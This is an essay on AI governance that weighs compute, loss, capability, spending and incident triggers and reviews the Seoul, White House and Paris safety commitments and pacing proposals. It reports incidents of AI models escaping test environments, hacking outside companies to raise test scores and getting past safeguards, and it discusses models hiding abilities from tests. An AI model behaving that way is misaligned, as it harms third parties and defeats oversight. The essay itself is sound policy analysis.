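Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations in December 2026. At that rate, it would take 10^26 / 6^t operations after t years. The requirement would fall tenfold every 15 months or so (log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years) and reach 10^24 after a little over two and a half years. The table also shows the hardware needed for a 29-day run, using the same assumptions about Nvidia's B200 chip as before.

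| Date | Compute needed | B200 chips | Power | Distance below a fixed 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 | 20,000 | 35 MW | None |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,400 | 5.8 MW | 6 times |
| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 560 | 1 MW | 36 times |
| July 2029 | 10^24 | 200 | 0.35 MW | 100 times |

If the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, then by mid-2029 a developer can build the dangerous capability with 1% of the compute that triggers any duty. A run just under the threshold would by then be equivalent to one of 10^28 operations today. The project also gets harder to find, because after about eight months a month-long run needs less than 10 MW, roughly the level at which satellite searches start to fail.

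A government could instead lower the threshold sixfold every year. The threshold would match the compute needed for the capability only if the government guessed the rate of efficiency gains correctly. If efficiency really grew threefold a year, a threshold of 10^24 in July 2029 would be six times too low, and if it grew tenfold, almost four times too high. Even with the right rate, the compute needed would fall to a sixth of the threshold just before each annual cut, so a project could reach the capability while staying under the threshold. Starting at 1.7 × 10^25 would prevent this. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter and bans runs above 10^24 from the outset.

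The harder problem with a schedule is that it ends up covering many people. By mid-2029 it would apply to anyone with three racks of B200s, which could include universities, hospitals and ordinary software companies. The government would then have to inspect a very large number of small sites or accept that it will miss some.

The example probably overstates how quickly small projects catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A sixfold gain that a leading company measures near 10^26 may therefore be smaller for a project training at 10^24. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's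 outputs, helps small projects catch up faster because it gives them abilities that another company paid to develop. I would not rely heavily on the example's exact dates, but a threshold left unrevised for several years is likely to be badly wrong.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

If efficiency undermines compute thresholds, an obvious remedy is to measure the model instead. The most prominent proposal of this kind is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. It measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. In the usual units, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model gives the correct token a geometric-average probability of about 50%.

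*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once models enter the window from about 0.7 down to 0.68. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

There may not be much time to agree on them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. OpenAI measured these scores on a small held-out set of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,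 Mowshowitz (2026) mentions one researcher's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, though he doubts it himself.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. The most serious is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

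The Epoch Capabilities Index, an independent measure that combines many benchmarks into a single score, gives the same order. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4.5 at 137.2 and o3 at 146.8, with uncertainty ranges that do not overlap.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the limit, since changes to training can worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might not agree on whether an unusual training objective or a new way of splitting text into tokens counts as cheating.

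Honest developers can also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any common limit. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fix this by comparing models on a shared dataset. They support the limit despite its flaws, as a standard that others can amend. They worry more that companies would keep improving their algorithms while the limit was in force. The unused improvements could leak to other developers or let a company that broke the limit catch up very quickly.

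A limit on pretraining has one remaining drawback, which is that it gives developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's proposal for a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it to develop stronger AI. The added measures cover the main gaps in a limit based on loss alone. But each needs an agreed test and threshold before it can trigger action, and two of them are much harder to measure than loss.

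### What capability tests miss

One problem with basing the trigger on finished models' scores is measurement error. If a government had set its trigger at 150 on Epoch AI's index, GPT-5's score in August 2025, six models in Epoch AI's data would have reached it by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen short by 0.07 points, but its uncertainty range ran from 146.6 to 152.6, so nobody could have said with confidence whether it had reached the trigger.

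A safety margin helps. A trigger at 147 would have covered Opus 4.5 and taken effect in June 2025 instead of August, but it would also have covered o3-pro and Grok 4, which may be false alarms if 150 was the level that mattered.

A margin works less well against errors that all point the same way, such as those that make the measured score too low. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both testing and training as loss falls. Testers may also fail to draw out an ability the model has. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for agents with basic and with carefully optimised tools and prompts, because better tools and prompts can raise a score without further training. The 2024 post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that outside evaluators with shallow access might overlook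 dangerous abilities that users, with more time and newer techniques, would later find.

Developers also choose much of what gets tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk. A company that leaves a capability off its list has no duty under its own framework to look for it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government build its own capacity to measure frontier models, including models used internally, and that this include private tests that developers can't train for.

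Benchmarks become less useful for setting triggers as models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, separated models well in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, close to the practical maximum of about 93% (some 6.5% of the questions contain errors). A trigger set near that maximum no longer distinguishes between strong models. This is also a problem for safety assessments. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on a model's risk, which requires tests that a dangerous model would pass and the current one fails. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to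 measure.

A high score is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score is only weak evidence that it can't. Auditors can make a low score stronger evidence by briefly training the model to bring out hidden abilities, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, but they need access to its weights or the developer's help.

### Money, automated research and incidents

Spending is easier to audit than capability. SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026, would cover developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff, and have trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill. Requiring both conditions largely answers Sacks's objection, because a small developer can pass the compute threshold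 while spending far less than $1 billion. Revenue is even easier to check, and California's existing law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $500 million a year for its stricter duties. But a revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that sells nothing while it works towards AGI.

Both could miss a low-budget project. A 10^26 run takes about 14 million hours of B200 time, which would cost about $56 million at an assumed rent of $4 an hour. Experiments, failed runs and salaries would add considerably to that, but a team that copied published methods could complete the run for far less than $1 billion. A state programme also need not publish accounts.

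The amount of AI research done by AI is a closer measure of the danger many people fear most, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this amount, with embedded outside evaluators to verify the figures. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) argues that this measure deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

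It is not obvious how to count AI's share of the work, though. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people still make every decision that matters, or write half of it and choose the experiments too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in deciding which computing counts as work on capabilities. They would rather include harmless activities than leave out ones that speed up AI, partly because companies will relabel their work to escape a limit. Lifland and colleagues would avoid counting the share by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A date is much easier to check than a percentage, although auditors would still have to establish what the newer models were doing.

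Using incidents as the trigger for action avoids having to forecast what a model might do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the law's effect. SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A trigger set that high would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe. If the trigger is lower, a company that reports openly may face more restrictions than a careless one that doesn't look for incidents, because it reports more of them.

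| Trigger | Actual or proposed figure | Who could measure it | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 or 10^25 operations | Developer, cloud provider or inspector; outsiders roughly | Large model with narrow or weak abilities | Efficient or distilled model |
| Measured capability | Log-perplexity of 0.68–0.7, the window Pachocki flags | Government or third-party testers | Strong test score with little practical danger | Hidden or undiscovered ability |
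| Spending or revenue | $1 billion on research; $500 million in revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | Rich company with cautious research | Frugal, new or state-funded project |
| AI's share of AI research | No model under nine months old may do it | Embedded evaluators | Routine coding help | Key decisions passed to AI in a few places |
| Incidents | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Developers and victims report to an agency | Accident caused by a faulty test set-up | Anything concealed, or that has not happened yet |

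### Combining triggers

A rule with two triggers can apply only when a project meets both, as in SB 27, or when it meets either. Requiring both leads to fewer false alarms but more misses. Regulators could reasonably let either trigger impose light duties, such as registration and reporting, and demand stronger evidence before halting a project. For example, a developer above 10^25 operations or $1 billion in spending would have to open its models to testing, and any restrictions would depend on the results.

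Someone also has to keep the limits up to date. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that under SB 27 the government would decide how the limits change over time. This avoids fixing in advance how fast they fall, but gives companies a reason to lobby whoever makes the decision.

Lifland and colleagues would eventually replace these proxies with a limit on risk itself, estimated by independent assessors. Their example is a maximum of 1% existential risk a month, which compounds to about 11% over a year if a company stays at the limit. Companies would then benefit from choosing safer designs, which they don't under a compute threshold. But assessors' estimates could differ enormously, and Lifland and colleagues accept that this subjectivity makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

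Most of this depends on access that governments have only to developers within their jurisdiction. The US government cannot test DeepSeek's next model before its release, audit the company's spending or ask how much of its research is done by AI. It can estimate the compute available to the company and test published models, so for foreign projects it would need a low compute trigger and a wide safety margin. If a project is hidden, the government may not be able to estimate even its compute.

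## Getting developers to sign voluntary safety commitments and keep them

A government with no legal authority over a developer can still ask it to make voluntary commitments. The easiest to get are those a developer can keep regardless of what its rivals do, such as publishing a safety framework, letting outsiders test its models or reporting incidents. These are less risky for a company than a joint limit on development speed, which can hurt companies that honour it while others don't. Developers made three notable sets of such commitments between May 2024 and November 2026, and the oldest was made long enough ago to check who kept it.

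### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The UK government noted that the group included companies from China and the Middle East. Neither of the later agreements has a Chinese signatory.

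Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

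That last clause is stronger than anything in the two later agreements, but the companies kept control of how it applied. They chose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and could change their approach later if they published their reasons. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing their models, so outside checking was optional. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, but every company had promised a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could see who had kept that promise.

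### Who kept the Seoul commitments

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, four more companies had joined and 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison written and since updated by METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

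METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the only signatory based in the European Union, which still had no framework in July 2026. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

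METR also checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. All twelve cover accountability, future updates and safeguards on deployed models. Fewer include the elements that could stop a project. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), or 30% of the signatories, included all nine elements, while Cohere included four.

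METR's assessment covers what companies wrote, which is easier to establish than what they did. METR also proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they are worth having. And a framework can contain an element in name only. For example, xAI's describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", whereas OpenAI's states that the company does not deploy a model with a "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. METR credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in xAI's framework linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They may have read different versions, but two careful readers could also disagree about whether a loosely worded promise exists.

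The promise to halt development has held up worst. METR counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had one in December 2025. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that all four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. This may not break the Seoul commitments, which let a company revise its approach if it explains why. Negotiators could close this gap by asking companies to give notice before weakening a new commitment, so that governments and customers have time to object.

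Promises of access are harder to track than promises to publish, because anyone can see when a document is missing from a company's website. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The public learned this only because journalists asked.

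### The White House Accord and its four layers

The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

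Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives their content in detail:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
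2. **An internal checking team.** These employees confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **An independent board committee.** Its members receive reports from the operating teams and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they found.

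If a model under test reaches the internet and breaks into another company's server, the internal controls should detect the connection and cut it. If they don't, the checking team should work out why they failed, and the external auditor should find the fault even if the team overlooks it or plays it down.

The board committee is most useful when managers know about a problem and do nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from staff and auditors can learn of such warnings even when executives dismiss them, and can act on them if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

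The main weakness is the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what it intends. A developer with weak controls could pass every audit if those controls worked as designed. The reported terms include no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, so the Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that respect. It is stronger on outside checking, which every signatory now has to arrange.

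It is unclear how independent that checking will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree to a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but auditors in other industries have needed rules on these points.

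Press accounts of the text mention no deadline or penalty. If there is no deadline, a company that has not yet hired an auditor is not late, so outsiders cannot count laggards as METR did after Seoul. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step that leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

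### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, President Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also supported it. The Dutch government's version from the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI without explanation. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China,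 Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories made joint promises in three areas. They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They would comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. They would also share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems, and governments would give whistleblowers confidential reporting channels.

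The promises specific to developers vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. But they only "recognize" the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time and "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards.

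The shutdown promise is the most concrete, but it covers only model operations the developer controls. Mistral publishes open-weight models, which others can run themselves, so the promise commits it to much less than it commits Anthropic.

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call too weak to be effective. The Call contains no shared risk limits, no deadlines and no penalties for developers who ignore it.

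| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Who signed | 16 companies, later 20 | Six companies and the US president | Ten companies and six governments at first; nine of each a day later |
| Main undertaking | Publish a framework; hold back a model whose risk stays above the threshold | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, share incident reports |
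| Deadline | February 2025, for the framework | None reported | None |
| Outside check | Optional | Required, but "independent" has no definition | Where "appropriate and proportionate" |
| Penalty | None | None reported | None |

Signing safety commitments is a poor guide to how careful a developer is. The next table covers the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026.

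| Company | Grade | Signed at Seoul | Framework by December 2025 | Signed the Accord | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes (Google) | Yes | Yes (Google) | No |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes (as Zhipu) | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | Not promised | No | No |
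| xAI | F | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | Not promised | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No | No | Yes |

xAI signed two of the three agreements and published its framework, yet it received a failing grade. Mistral signed the Paris Call after missing the Seoul deadline by 21 months. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud signed none of the three, although both were among the 17 Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024.

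### What persuades a reluctant developer to sign

Competition for staff may be the most underrated pressure on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice, though he names no examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. The tactic also works only on companies that compete for the same people, so it would put little pressure on a state laboratory.

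Customers can make an audit a condition of buying. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, what they examined and what they left out. The accounting body AICPA and the certifier AIUC have already combined a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, which they repeat every quarter. But customers mostly want assurance about the product they use, and an audit of that product may not cover a more dangerous model that the developer keeps for itself.

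The evidence on investors is less encouraging. Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Investors who have read warnings like these and still want to buy are unlikely to insist on caution. A listing does help in one way, because shareholders can sue a developer that misleads them, for example by claiming to have controls it doesn't have.

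Reputation matters most just after something has gone wrong. The Accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg used the occasion to stress the need for public confidence. A company under that pressure wants a visible commitment quickly and may not mind if it is vague. Governments therefore have the best chance of getting dates and named auditors into the text before the signing ceremony, while the company still needs the publicity.

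The threat of legislation can make all these promises more attractive to companies that believe it. The US government sent mixed signals in 2026. On 2 June, Trump created a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Later that month, the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, which gave developers a reason to cooperate with officials whether or not the law required it. But Trump had also resisted calls for new safety rules, so a company that ignored the Accord had little reason to expect a federal law in response.

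### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks these pressures amount to a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". A developer builds AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, which rivals can then adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices. Its analyses of risk also help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. If this works, a safety-focused company reduces the danger from other companies' models as well as its own.

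The spread of safety frameworks gives the argument some support. The first company began piloting one in September 2023, and eleven more had published theirs by the end of 2025. But METR had proposed the frameworks and two governments had asked companies to write them, so competition was not the only cause. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, are a more recent test. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Amodei writes that the Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The steps are only loosely similar, because a company can satisfy the Accord with an outside auditor who doesn't have employee-like access.

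Amodei concedes the main difficulty, which is that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also accelerates the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz argues more harshly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that its rivals copy both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the strategy speeds up the race in return for safety practices that won't be good enough at the end of it. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in first place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

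Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes happens. The dispute largely depends on how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, which neither can show. Companies can also imitate each other in lowering their standards. Anthropic, whose example was supposed to raise other companies' standards, was one of the four companies that weakened their pause pledges.

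### Whether the industry can police itself

Some critics think the whole approach is a mistake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an essay by Amodei that compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that a developer can ask the evaluators it invited in to leave, whereas bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and the threat of heavy fines gives them authority.

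Karpf also sees a problem with evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for a job at the company they are checking. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a large stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts.

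The Enron case supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's. US law already required listed companies to have their accounts audited, but this did not prevent the failure. Enron chose and paid its auditor and also bought consulting from it. Congress responded with rules on auditors' independence and a new body to inspect them. This suggests that a law ordering AI developers to hire auditors would not be enough either, unless it also settled who pays the auditors and who checks their work. Desai found those questions unanswered in the Accord, which the companies signed 12 days after Karpf's article appeared.

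The best reply to Karpf is that a company can bring in an auditor this month, whereas a statute may take years, and that lawmakers can copy a working practice more easily than they can invent one. Frontier safety frameworks, for example, began as a voluntary experiment, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds detail that many voluntary frameworks lacked, such as measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

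Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, and only in ways that favour Anthropic. The accusation about self-regulation has been harder to sustain since November, when Amodei called for legislation with mandatory audits and embedded evaluators. He added that compliance should not shield companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The accusation of favouring Anthropic is still somewhat plausible, because the company already does much of what he would require of others.

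Voluntary commitments can also delay the laws they are supposed to prepare for. A government that dislikes regulation can cite a signed accord as proof that the problem is under control, roughly as Sacks did with the one in September. The risk is greatest when the commitment has no deadline and nobody publishes the results, because lawmakers then have no record of failure to act on. After Seoul, they could at least see that eight of the 20 signatories had not done what they promised.

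## Keeping a slowdown together when a developer stays out

Promising to slow down is harder than promising to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, because the value of slowing down to each developer depends on how many others do the same. In 2026 the heads of several leading US companies publicly supported pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Meta refused and so became a holdout, meaning a developer that stays out of an agreement others are willing to join.

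### The proposals of July and September 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not commit to slowing down. They wanted government involvement because each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government steps in.

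Around the same time, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test tried to raise their scores by attacking outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

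On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer.

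His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company takes them in, as Anthropic promised to do immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

A domestic holdout matters most at the second step. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied favourably on the day the essay appeared, though agreeing with an essay is much less than accepting a particular limit. Microsoft's position is unclear. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists its chief executive among those who agreed within hours, but *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft never publicly accepted the proposal.

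### Meta's refusal

Zuckerberg answered a few days later that each company should look after its own safety. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that every developer has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so alone. He added that companies already face significant liability for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, he wrote, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He also thinks companies should spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports a later interview in which he said there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

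Companies do sometimes slow down alone. Besides Meta's delay, OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But these delays lasted weeks or months, and Meta delayed a product release, which does not show that it slowed the research Amodei wants to pace.

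The commercial incentive is also weaker for models a company uses only internally, since customers never see them. Even for products that customers do see, commercial success is a poor guide to safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about how its popular platforms might harm children. Whether the threat of such payments makes developers careful enough is a question about liability law.

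Zuckerberg may also have had a competitive reason to refuse. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and a common limit would tend to keep developers in their current positions. Meta signed the White House Accord, but the Accord's reported terms do not limit the speed of development, so a slowdown among the other leading developers would still not include Meta.

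### Does one holdout end a slowdown?

This example shows when a slowdown fails because one developer stays out. Suppose there are five developers, and each would lose 10 units of whatever it values by slowing down.

In case A, each developer that slows makes the world somewhat safer, which is worth 8 to every developer, including itself. If all five slow, each gets 5 × 8 − 10 = 30. If one stays out, the other four each get 4 × 8 − 10 = 22, and the holdout gets 32 because it avoids the loss of 10 from slowing. In case B, slowing brings no benefit unless all five take part, and then it is worth 40 to each. If all five slow, each again gets 30, but if one stays out, the other four each get −10.

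A holdout may also win customers. The middle column shows case A if each holdout takes customers worth 5 from each developer that slows. The first number in each cell is the result for a developer that slows, and the second is the result for one that doesn't.

| Developers that slow | Case A | Case A with lost customers | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 / – | 30 / – | 30 / – |
| 4 | 22 / 32 | 17 / 52 | −10 / 0 |
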